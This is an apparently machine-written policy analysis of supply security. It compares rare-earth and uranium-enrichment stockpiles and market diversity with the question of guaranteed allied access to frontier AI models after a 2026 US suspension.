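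The yttrium shortage has shown the difference. In October 2026, a year after signing the framework with the United States, Japan was asking it to persuade China to relax its controls. A joint stockpile would also face a problem that oil stockpiles don't. If China revived its October 2025 rules, an American company would need a Chinese licence to send Chinese-origin dysprosium to Japan. The company could ignore the rule but might then lose its own supply. The IAEA avoided this problem by refusing to buy uranium over which a supplier kept a veto.

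### Many small stocks, and the factories to use them

A government that stores crude oil needs only a few grades, but a mineral reserve needs a separate stock of each important material, because terbium, for example, cannot replace yttrium. Officials must guess which of several dozen materials a supplier will restrict and how much industry will need when that happens.

The quantities are often small, however, and cheap to buy before a crisis. Japan's import figures imply that it normally takes about 1,570 tonnes of yttrium a year. At the October prices, a year's supply would cost very roughly:

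1.57 million kg × $9 ≈ $14 million inside China

1.57 million kg × $1,150 ≈ $1.8 billion outside China

Nobody could buy that much at either price without moving the market, and customs tonnages may include material that isn't pure yttrium oxide. Even so, a government could have bought generous stocks of many such materials for less than the cost of one emergency purchase. Buying some of each material early is a better policy than trying to predict which one will be restricted next.

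The form of the material in a stockpile matters as much as the amount. Until 2025 the American company MP Materials sent rare earths from its mine in California to China for processing, so the United States would have needed Chinese factories to use a stockpile of that ore. Separated oxides are more useful, but only if someone outside China can turn them into metal. Sanderson identifies only one proven producer outside China of both light and heavy magnet metals at scale, a British plant that can make about 2,500 tonnes of metals and alloys a year.

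Finished magnets need no further processing, but a magnet made for one motor may not fit another, so a government would have to stock thousands of designs. For the same reason, the IAEA bank stores uranium hexafluoride instead of fuel assemblies. For rare earths, the most practical choice is probably a stock of oxides and metals, plus long-term contracts that keep a few metal and magnet plants open outside China. Those plants will cost more to run than Chinese ones, and someone has to pay the difference in the years before a restriction, when their products look unnecessarily expensive.

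## Replacing Russian uranium enrichment after 2022

Russia kept selling enriched uranium after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but its Western customers decided to stop buying from it. They had longer to prepare than Japan did when China cut off its supply of heavy rare earths, but they had a similar problem. Russian enrichment had been cheap for so long that Western companies had not built enough capacity to do without it.

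### How Russia took over the American market

Under a 1993 disarmament agreement known as Megatons to Megawatts, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into some 15,000 tonnes of reactor fuel for the United States. Over the next two decades, this supplied roughly half the enriched uranium that American reactors used and earned Russia about $17 billion.

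This was an excellent bargain for disarmament, but it left little reason to modernise American enrichment. The old US plants pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, which took about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit (SWU). Centrifuges need about 50. At $40 a megawatt-hour, the electricity for one SWU would cost:

2.5 × $40 = $100 in an old American plant

0.05 × $40 = $2 in a centrifuge plant

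USEC, the company that took over the government's enrichment plants, was also the American agent for the Russian uranium, and could often buy it for less than it cost to enrich uranium in its own plants. It closed its Ohio plant in 2001 and stopped enriching in Kentucky in 2013, the year the Russian programme ended. USEC ran short of money while trying to build American centrifuges, and in 2014 it went through bankruptcy and became Centrus Energy. Urenco's plant in New Mexico was then the only commercial enrichment plant in the country.

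Russia had switched to centrifuges decades earlier, and after the Cold War it had far more capacity than its own reactors needed. It now has more than 40% of the world's total. Demand fell when Japan shut its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and by 2018 a separative work unit (SWU) of enrichment cost less than $40 on the spot market. A new Western plant would have lost money at that price. Buying from Russia made sense for each utility that did so, but none was paying for spare capacity elsewhere.

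### What utilities still buy

American utilities were still buying about a quarter of their enrichment from Russia in 2025. The figures come from EIA's *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), an annual survey by the US government's energy statistics agency:

| Year | From Russia, million SWU | All purchases, million SWU | Russian share | Average price per SWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.95 | 14.22 | 28% | $100 |
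| 2022 | 3.41 | 14.18 | 24% | $101 |
| 2023 | 4.14 | 15.24 | 27% | $107 |
| 2024 | 3.04 | 15.16 | 20% | $98 |
| 2025 | 3.28 | 12.71 | 26% | $109 |

Russia's share jumped in 2025 mainly because utilities bought less enrichment overall. Their purchases from Russia grew by only 8%. Still, the share was just 17% a decade earlier, according to nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

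Russia supplied about 31% of the European Union's uranium enrichment in 2021. Its share rose to about 38% in 2023, partly because operators of Soviet-designed reactors were stocking up, and then fell. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Market observatory*, which monitors the nuclear fuel market for the EU, puts it at 22.6% in 2025, or 2.74 million SWU. S&P Global notes that the volume grew that year, from 2.45 million SWU.

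### A ban with more than three years of waivers

The US ban on Russian low-enriched uranium (LEU) took effect in August 2024 and runs until the end of 2040. Until January 2028, however, the Department of Energy can issue waivers, up to an annual limit that falls only slightly, from 477 tonnes in 2024 to 459 in 2027. The EU's figures imply that each kilogram of Russian product delivered there in 2025 contained about 8.1 SWU of enrichment. At that ratio, the waivers for 2024 allowed:

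477,000 × 8.1 ≈ 3.9 million SWU

This is almost exactly what American utilities bought from Russia in 2021, so the ban has so far affected plans more than deliveries. Delaying the cutoff was reasonable, because stopping the fuel in 2024 would have hurt American utilities before anyone could build a replacement, and a fixed end date gave other suppliers a reason to start building.

Since November 2024, Russia has required an export licence for each shipment to the United States. Refusing these licences would have caused the sudden shortage that the waivers were meant to prevent, but the purchases of 2025 show that Russia let the trade continue.

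The European Union has no comparable ban. *СМИ* (Куницына, 2026), an article for a Russian state broadcaster, reports that the European Commission had hoped to propose measures in the summer of 2025 but held back because the nuclear industry depended too heavily on Russia. In early December 2026 a Commission spokesperson said only that work was continuing. A Russian state outlet has an interest in stressing Europe's dependence, but the EU's own figures support the claim that Europe is dependent.

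### New centrifuges and who pays for them

Money is not the main obstacle. Utilities in the United States paid an average of $109 per SWU in 2025, while new long-term contracts cost about $170. The average had barely moved because all of that year's deliveries came under long-term contracts, many of them signed when enrichment was cheap. If the Russian supply cost the average price, replacing it at the new one would cost an extra:

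3.28 million × ($170 − $109) ≈ $200 million a year

That is about 26 cents per megawatt-hour when spread over all American nuclear electricity. Even if every enrichment contract rose to $170, the increase would be about a dollar per megawatt-hour.

Building the plants takes much longer than finding the money:

| Project | New capacity, SWU a year | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco, first expansions in New Mexico and the Netherlands | About 1.45 million | In stages from 2025 |
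| Orano, southern France | 2.5 million | From 2028, complete around 2030 |
| Centrus, Ohio | Not yet fixed | From about 2029 |
| Orano, Tennessee | Not yet fixed | Early 2030s |
| Urenco, second expansion in New Mexico | 2.1 million | By 2036 |

Orano expects to spend about €1.7 billion on its French expansion, or €680 for each SWU of annual capacity. At that rate, enough capacity to replace America's Russian purchases would cost around €2.2 billion. Congress had set aside $2.7 billion for enrichment on condition that the import ban became law, and in January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to Orano, a Centrus subsidiary and General Matter, an American start-up. The total roughly matches the estimated cost of replacing Russian supply, but the department will pay it out over ten years, and only Orano's award is for ordinary reactor fuel, while the other two are for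 more highly enriched fuel.

The companies mainly worry that Russian supply will return. A centrifuge plant runs for decades, and its owners would suffer if a peace settlement reopened the market and prices fell as they did after 2011. A ban lasting until 2040 helps, though Congress could repeal it. Long contracts help more, because the customer has to pay regardless of the market. Urenco's commercial chief described a record order book in World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). Urenco's ownership probably helps too, because its shareholders have reasons beyond profit to keep fuel supplies secure. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest.

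The United States will still depend on foreign companies when Russian fuel deliveries stop. *Urenco expands, Europe moves unevenly away from Rosatom* (Digges, 2026), a report for the environmental group Bellona, cites an estimate that Urenco already meets about 70% of American demand. That looks too high for 2025, because Russia and France together provided 43% of what utilities bought, leaving at most 57% for Urenco. But Bellona's expert, Dmitry Gorchakov, is probably right that the United States will give up Russian enrichment "primarily thanks to Urenco". Replacing a hostile supplier with a friendly one improves security, even if it does little for national independence.

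### Whether America and Europe can leave together

European utilities have been buying much more enrichment than their reactors use. In 2025 they took delivery of 12.1 million SWU, while the fuel they loaded contained 9.1 million. The 3 million difference, most of which presumably went into stock, exceeded their purchases from Russia. On paper, the EU as a whole could have stopped buying Russian enrichment that year and still fuelled its reactors, although it would have added little to its stocks.

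That 3 million SWU is also close to what the United States has to replace. If European utilities stopped adding to their stocks but went on buying from Russia, Western plants could in principle send the spare output to America. Both could not use it at once. If the United States and the EU had left together in 2025, the shortfall would have been roughly:

3.3 + 2.7 − 3.0 = 3.0 million SWU a year

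The first Urenco expansions and Orano's expansion in France should add nearly 4 million separative work units of annual capacity, so the United States and Europe could probably both stop using Russian enrichment by about 2030, two years after the American waivers end. This estimate relies on a single year of unusually low American purchases, and new reactors would increase demand. Still, it suggests that the United States can meet its deadline if Europe phases out Russian enrichment more slowly, which may be one reason the European Commission hasn't hurried.

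Enrichers can also get more fuel out of the centrifuges they have by using more natural uranium. Enrichment splits natural uranium (the feed) into enriched product and depleted leftovers called tails. The work required is:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ x)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If the operator leaves more uranium-235 in the tails, each kilogram of product needs more feed but less work. For uranium enriched to 4.05%, the European average in 2025, the formula gives:

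| Uranium-235 left in the tails | Natural uranium per kg of product | SWU per kg of product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 7.5 kg | 6.7 |
| 0.30% | 9.1 kg | 5.4 |

Moving from the first row to the second saves 19% of the enrichment, a little less than Russia's share of the EU market. But it takes 21% more natural uranium, which at recent prices would cost at least as much as the enrichment saved. The extra uranium also has to go through a conversion plant before enrichment, and Rosatom did 24% of the EU's conversion in 2025, up from 22% the year before. Using this method to replace Russian enrichment could therefore increase dependence on Russian conversion. Euratom Supply Agency's *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists conversion among the remaining dependencies.

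### Fuel for advanced reactors

Many advanced reactor designs need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Russia was the only commercial supplier. The American developer TerraPower had planned to buy the first fuel for its Wyoming reactor from Russia. In December 2022, it announced a delay of at least two years because it could no longer do so.

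The West had working plants it could expand to make ordinary fuel, but almost none for HALEU. Enrichers would not build production lines for reactors that might never open, and developers could hardly sell reactors that had no fuel. HALEU also takes more work to enrich, with a kilogram at 19.75% requiring about 45 SWU by the formula above, nearly seven times as much as a kilogram of ordinary European fuel.

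The US government broke the deadlock by becoming the customer. It paid Centrus to build a demonstration line of 16 centrifuges in Ohio, which began producing HALEU in 2023 and can make about 900 kilograms a year. In April 2025 the Department of Energy began allocating HALEU from government stocks to developers. The stocks had modest success in getting the first projects started while the country had no commercial production, partly because the amounts were small and the department could choose the recipients. A fleet of advanced reactors would soon need far more than the demonstration line can make, which is why two of the three awards in 2026 went to HALEU.

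### Assemblies for Soviet-designed reactors

About twenty reactors in the EU are VVERs, Soviet-designed reactors whose hexagonal fuel assemblies Rosatom traditionally supplied. Their operators can use additional uranium enriched in France or New Mexico only if someone can put it into assemblies that fit. The Euratom Supply Agency says most EU utilities have at least two possible fabricators, but calls the VVER operators' reliance on a single design and supplier a "significant vulnerability".

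Ukraine took about 17 years to establish a tested alternative to Russian fuel for its larger VVERs. It loaded the first test assemblies from Westinghouse in 2005 and larger batches in 2010, but some were damaged, and Westinghouse had to strengthen the design before deliveries resumed. By the time of the full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine could stop ordering Russian fuel. The first Westinghouse reload at one of its smaller VVERs followed in 2023.

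Other countries have benefited from that work. Finland and Bulgaria loaded Westinghouse fuel in 2024, and Digges reports that Finland and the Czech Republic are switching faster than Slovakia. Slovakia's newest reactor, Mochovce 4, will start on Russian fuel while Westinghouse and the French company Framatome license replacements. Bulgaria still needs exemptions from EU sanctions to import certain Russian parts because no other supplier makes adequate versions.

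Armenia, which is outside the EU, also faces political pressure. Its government has used Western contractors for safety work at its Soviet-designed plant, and Moscow has warned that this could jeopardise Rosatom's safety guarantees. A supplier can punish a customer for looking elsewhere without cutting off fuel, by threatening to withdraw the engineering support that the reactor also depends on.

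### Why the fuel banks had no visible role

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is far too small to replace Russia. At 8.1 SWU per kilogram, its 61 (or perhaps 92) tonnes of uranium contain 0.5 to 0.75 million SWU of enrichment. Russia delivered about 6 million to American and EU utilities in 2025, so the bank could have covered:

0.5 ÷ 6.0 × 12 = 1 month

0.75 ÷ 6.0 × 12 = 1.5 months

The bank's conditions would have ruled out using it to replace Russian enriched uranium anyway, since it serves only countries that can't buy fuel elsewhere. Most of Rosatom's Western customers could still buy from Rosatom, but they or their governments had decided that they should stop. The United States also lacks the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the bank requires, because as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it puts only some of its facilities under inspection.

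Even a generous interpretation of the reserves' rules would not have helped much. After a large withdrawal from its bank, the IAEA would soon have had to buy replacement uranium in the same tight market. The Angarsk reserve is in Russia, and American utilities could get waivers to import Russian uranium without trying the US government's reserve first. None of the three reserves includes fuel assemblies for VVER reactors.

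The bank could still have supplied a small country that Russia cut off, but even Bulgaria, which lost its Russian gas in 2022, kept receiving Russian nuclear fuel.

Utilities relied on their own stocks instead. American reactor owners held 20% more enriched uranium at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2021. EU utilities hold enough uranium for more than three reloads on average, although some of it still needs enrichment or fabrication. Every EU utility has enough for at least one reload. These private stocks are much larger than the IAEA's, and their owners can use them without anyone's permission.

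### Replacement time

Replacement time is how long it takes before substitute capacity works. A reserve is adequate only if it lasts at least that long. The formula for mineral stockpiles, rearranged, gives the size it needs to be:

reserve needed = replacement time × (annual use − annual supply still arriving)

American utilities load fuel made from about 45 million pounds of natural uranium in an average year, and Russia enriches roughly 26% of it. Losing Russian enrichment would therefore leave a gap of about 11.6 million pounds a year. At the end of 2025, the utilities held enriched uranium equivalent to 51.8 million pounds, but much of that is working stock on its way to a reactor. If the 43.2 million they held in 2021 is the normal working level, the spare stock would last:

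(51.8 − 43.2) ÷ 11.6 ≈ 0.74 years, or about nine months

If nothing else changed, a stock that size would run out around September 2028, while Orano's French expansion was still starting up. Utilities have until the end of 2027 to buy more, and they can compete for the output that European utilities are now storing. They probably won't run out of fuel, but those without contracts for 2028 may have to pay high prices for it.

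The IAEA bank would be much more useful to a country with a single reactor, because it could cover most of the time a supplier needs to expand. It could supply one reactor for three to four and a half years, and Orano expects its French expansion to take about five years from the decision to the first output. If the country also had to qualify a new fuel assembly design, as Ukraine did, even several banks of that size might not be enough.

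A reserve can run out before work on replacing the lost supply begins, because that work starts only when someone places an order. Western governments knew in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, that they might one day want to stop buying from Rosatom, but Orano didn't approve the expansion of its French enrichment plant until October 2023. Ordering some spare capacity in 2014 would have looked wasteful for eight years, but it would have shortened the wait for replacement supply by more time than any fuel bank could have covered.

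## Whether diverse markets secure supply without guarantees

Western utilities are replacing Russian enrichment by ordering from Russia's competitors and adding to their own stocks, without help from any fuel bank. This fits many economists' argument that a buyer with several competing suppliers needs neither a guarantee nor a national plant, because if one seller stops, another will take the order.

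### The case for relying on the market

In July 1913 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, defended its growing use of imported oil in place of British coal. Hansard (1913) records his answer: "Safety and certainty in oil lie in variety, and in variety alone." Churchill wanted the navy to depend on no single country, company, route or oilfield. The navy had plenty of oil to choose from, since it burned less than 200,000 tons a year and the world produced nearly 50 million.

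Churchill showed much less trust in markets in the rest of the speech. The price of oil had almost doubled in two years, and he said the open market was becoming "an open mockery". He was sure the navy could always find oil but feared that sellers would overcharge it. So he also planned a large reserve, contracts of about five years and British control of some of the supply at its source. The next year the government bought a controlling stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP.

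The MIT economist M. A. Adelman later made a stronger argument, pointing out in the policy magazine Regulation (2004) that tankers can easily change course, so nearly every barrel competes with every other and "a seller cannot isolate any customer". Adelman had predicted in July 1973 that an embargo would fail for this reason. When Arab producers tried one that October, the United States fared slightly worse than Japan and slightly better than Western Europe. Adelman blames the queues at American petrol stations on price controls, and the jump in world prices on producers' joint output cuts and panic buying.

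Nordhaus (2009), in *The Economics of an Integrated World Oil Market*, compares the oil market to a bathtub. Producers fill it, consumers drain it, and only the totals affect the price. If the United States refuses oil from an unreliable country, that country sells elsewhere, and the oil it displaces goes to the United States. The same reshuffling happens when a producer embargoes one buyer. Nordhaus tested this by comparing the prices of 31 kinds of crude from around the world. The median correlation between their prices was 0.997, compared with 0.75 for standard saw logs within the American Pacific Northwest.

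Taylor and Van Doren, of the libertarian Cato Institute, went further, calling worries about blackmail by oil and gas producers "only a bit less far-fetched than worries about alien invasion".

The nuclear industry made a milder claim in the World Nuclear Association's 2006 proposal, which treated the ordinary market as the main protection for reactors and a pooled guarantee as the back-up. Perhaps the best evidence that the market can protect reactors is Tarapur, a pair of American-built reactors in India. After a 1978 US export law ended American fuel deliveries, France took over, followed by China in the 1990s and Russia in 2001. The sellers' governments disagreed about what India had to promise in return, so India could usually find one that would deliver.

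The Euratom Supply Agency must sign European Union utilities' contracts for nuclear material, and it uses this power to discourage heavy reliance on one source. Uranium supply is fairly diverse. World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* (2026) lists Canada as the largest source for both European and American utilities in 2025, closely followed by Kazakhstan. But the policy didn't stop the EU from depending heavily on Russia for enrichment. Individual buyers can also depend on one source even when total supply is diverse, and the operator of a Soviet-designed reactor gains little from a French utility's contract with Canada.

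### What the argument assumes

Diverse markets secure supply only if several things are true:

- There are several sellers, and they answer to different governments.
- One seller's product can replace another's.
- The sellers don't all depend on the same route, factory or input.
- A single shock rarely hits all of them at once.

| | Independent sellers | Interchangeable goods | No shared chokepoint | Separate shocks |
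|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | Yes | Mostly | No | Not in 2026 |
| Pipeline gas | Few | Yes, where a pipe or terminal exists | No | Usually |
| Heavy rare earths | Hardly any outside China | Not one metal for another | No | No |
| Enrichment | Four main ones | Yes, until fabrication | Fabrication, for some reactors | Usually |

Oil passes the first two tests easily. However, many of its largest exporters ship through the Strait of Hormuz, and Argus Media's *Oil demand to fall at fastest pace since Covid* (2026) reports that world supply fell by 10.1 million barrels a day in March 2026. The market spread that loss but couldn't eliminate it. IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) credits other routes, other suppliers and flexible refiners, alongside stocks, with preventing a much worse outcome.

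Diverse markets fail to secure pipeline gas for a different reason, which is that a supplier can cut off one customer while still serving others. Adelman thought this was impossible with oil. When Gazprom stopped supplying Bulgaria in April 2022, it kept sending gas through Bulgaria to Serbia and Hungary. Nordhaus had limited the argument for relying on markets to crude oil, and Taylor and Van Doren were wrong to extend their confidence to gas.

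The rare earth market clearly fails Nordhaus's own test of an integrated market, which is that prices in different places differ by little more than the cost of transport. In October 2026, despite Japan's years of preparation, yttrium cost at least 125 times as much outside China as inside.

The enrichment market comes closest to the oil market, and it may protect buyers better against a single hostile seller. But the alternatives that protect a buyer in a crisis often exist because someone paid for them long before. After Bulgaria lost its Russian gas, it could turn to Westinghouse for nuclear fuel only because Ukraine had helped develop that fuel when Russian fuel was cheap and few other buyers saw a need for an alternative.

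### Public stocks and private ones

A market can also protect buyers by storing goods. A trader who expects a shortage buys early and sells when the price rises. Suppose oil costs $80 a barrel, and there is a 10% chance that a crisis will raise it to $200 within a year. Otherwise the price stays the same. If storage and interest cost $8, the trader's expected profit per barrel is:

0.1 × $200 + 0.9 × $80 − $80 − $8 = $4

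Now suppose the government builds a reserve large enough to hold the crisis price to $150:

0.1 × $150 + 0.9 × $80 − $80 − $8 = −$1

Brian Wright and Jeffrey Williams modelled oil storage in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions* (1982) and found that public storage displaces part of the private storage that would otherwise exist. Economists call this crowding out, and it means that a country gains less protection than the size of the government's reserve suggests.

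They also found a good reason for governments to store oil anyway. Traders who expect price controls in a crisis will store too little, because they would pay for storage in ordinary years but couldn't sell at a high price when the crisis came. A promise not to impose controls might solve this, but few traders would believe it after the price controls of the 1970s.

Even without price controls, private stocks are likely to be too small for rare shocks, because a trader earns the crisis price on each barrel but nothing for helping to prevent a recession. Released oil lowers the price for every buyer, so Nordhaus would compare the US reserve with the shortfall in world supply. He thinks the number of days of American imports it could replace is irrelevant.

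Experience supports this, though it doesn't show how large a public reserve should be. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers*, which generally favours markets, says that private oil inventories and spare production capacity were both very low when demand surged in 2003–08. Europe's unusually low gas storage in 2026 is a more recent example. However, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future cites the economist Joel Darmstadter's view that withdrawals from the US reserve could have only very modest effects on prices over longer periods. A reserve is therefore best suited to a shock that ends before the stored oil runs out.

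Nuclear utilities are an exception to the tendency to store too little, because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power and the owner of an idle reactor bears much of the loss. The fuel banks are also too small to discourage anyone from keeping their own fuel stocks.

For an AI user, the equivalent of a private stock is a second model that staff have tested and can switch to. A generous government guarantee might discourage users from preparing this backup too. A hospital that expects the health ministry to restore its AI service within hours has less reason to spend money testing a replacement. The guarantee could still be worthwhile, but its designers should account for the reduction in private preparation.

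### Several American companies and one American government

AI only partly passes the first test. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts about four substantial providers of closed models. They compete intensely. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

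This protects customers well against a price rise, a technical failure or a company withdrawing a product, but much less against the US government, which could send every American developer the kind of letter Anthropic received in June 2026.

The companies also depend heavily on TSMC's chips. A war over Taiwan would therefore hurt them all, though slowly, because chips already installed would keep running. Most AI compute is also in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's total has gone there since 2022, and about 10% to China.

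AI models are easier to interchange. Many developers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can sometimes switch models by changing only the web address, access key and model name. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying that Chinese model this way on its release day. The model cost half as much as Opus 5.5.

Connecting to a new model is easier than checking that it works. A bank must check that the model reads contracts accurately, uses the bank's software correctly and doesn't invent figures. Instructions that staff wrote for one model may work badly with another, and a regulator may want new evidence before a hospital relies on the replacement. The software Leicht recommends to make changing vendors easier is cheap compared with building a national model, and it is useful even if no government ever cuts off access.

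### Open-weight models as an exit

If Washington restricts every closed American model, buyers can still run open-weight models on their own servers. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones in ability, and several researchers have tried to measure how long the lag is.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI tracks a similar gap on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cover only cybersecurity. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with published questions from those with secret questions.

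| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
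| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

A lag of three months is probably too optimistic for most work. Developers can tune a model to do well on published questions, which may explain why the lag is longer on secret ones. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Even so, customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June could download a rough equivalent before the end of the year. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, came out in December and matched Fable 5's score at its launch on 9 June.

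Running such a model takes more than a laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports. At one byte each they fill 3,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia GB200 chip holds about 186:

3,000 ÷ 186 ≈ 16 chips

At $10 an hour per chip, the rental price in the Carnegie model, one copy would cost:

16 × $10 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1.4 million a year

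A ministry or hospital group could afford that, and one copy can serve many people at once. Finding the chips may be harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, with suitable chips in 30 of them. If Washington restricted every closed model, millions of users would want that capacity in the same week. Even without an American cut-off, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

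The best open models are also Chinese. A buyer who runs one at home doesn't have to send data to China, but can't easily rule out flaws or political bias that the developer built in. A larger uncertainty, which Leicht raises, is whether Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models once other countries rely on them. If they stopped, buyers would keep the weights they had, but those would fall further behind newer models.

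A buyer can avoid Chinese models by choosing Ergo, but would give up 84 days of progress, by Raschka's figures, and still depend on American policy for future releases. Using both is safer, since Washington and Beijing are unlikely to stop publication at the same time. Their rivalry also gives each a reason to let publication continue. An American cut-off would send customers to Chinese models, just as German utilities left for Urenco in 1979, and many might never return.

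### Which uses can tolerate the lag

For routine work, a lag of a few months hardly matters. Fable 5 disappeared after only three days, so its users were using weaker models the week before. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to gain ground in repetitive automation. For these uses, the market already provides most of what a guarantee would, as long as the buyer has tested a replacement and has somewhere to run it.

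Using an older model does more harm in competitive work. A software company using a model three months behind its rival's may write code more slowly or pay staff to correct more mistakes. It could survive that for a few weeks, but over a year it might lose customers. Leicht expects small differences between models to become decisive in more industries, as small differences in speed already are in financial trading. Leicht may overestimate how quickly most companies make use of a better model, but the lag will become more harmful if the prediction is even partly right.

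For some research, older models can't substitute for the newest one. If only the newest model can solve a problem in mathematics or drug design, giving an older one more time won't help. A laboratory can wait for open models to catch up, unless a competitor solves the problem first.

Cybersecurity is the hardest case. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is already dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that when Epoch AI gave it security patches that had not yet reached Firefox users, it used them to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A defender who loses access to the closed models can still match criminals who use GLM-5.3, but would be half a year behind an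 attacker who has the best closed models.

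## What a guarantee of AI access could promise

Open-weight models are a poor substitute in cyber defence, so the agencies responsible for it have more to gain from guaranteed access than most buyers do. Allied governments asked Washington for a guarantee within days of the June 2026 suspension. By early December no government was known to have received one, although some of their agencies had obtained the models they wanted.

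### What allies asked for and what they got

The G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, while both of Anthropic's new models were switched off. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, several delegates talked with Lutnick about a scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban. Diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said the partners could be countries or companies. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* says the scheme was meant to strengthen cyber defences against rivals such as China. The summit produced nine declarations, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, but nothing public suggests that the governments ever agreed on the scheme.

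The name is still used for a White House programme that gives companies access to new models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Until July, Anthropic and OpenAI chose the early users of their most powerful models themselves. The administration then began to dictate the choice, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. An ally that had spent months courting Anthropic now had to persuade the White House as well.

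The European Union sought a guarantee of AI access through Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains and critical minerals. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). France had objected to EU membership until it received informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American controls on chip technology. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, then went to Washington to sign, and asked mainly for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that he came home without even an informal promise.

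The Commission signed anyway. Its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026), mentions supply chains and business opportunities but not access to models. The day before, Viola had warned that American limits could harden Europe's stance by adding to the fear that outsiders can switch off its technology (Dinzeo, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*, 2026). The EU had successfully negotiated its own obligations to Washington, but not what Washington would supply.

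In November the United States tried to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact. EU countries objected to the pact's vague definitions, its language on superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). The United States, India and eight other countries signed the new declaration in mid-November (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). It sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026), but protecting technology from outsiders is a different task from keeping members supplied.

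Allies got access case by case. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, when the controls ended, Anthropic was planning to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)).

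Britain had been one of the few countries allowed to evaluate Mythos early, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It reversed the decision within weeks, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Although Britain is one of America's closest allies, it apparently had no published rule to appeal to when it lost access.

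### Seven designs and the evening of 12 June

Proposals for a firmer promise of access differ mainly in who would make it. A practical test of each is whether it would have preserved access for a foreign hospital using Fable 5 and a foreign cyber-defence agency already using Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

| Design | What the buyer gets | Who holds the model | Who could have stopped supply | What the buyer gives | Supplied on 12 June? |
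|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pledge to allies | No restrictions on allied users | US developer | US government, unless a law bound it | Perhaps security commitments | Only with a binding law and a way to identify allied users |
| Parity with US customers | The same models as the US market | US developer | US government | Sites and power for data centres | No |
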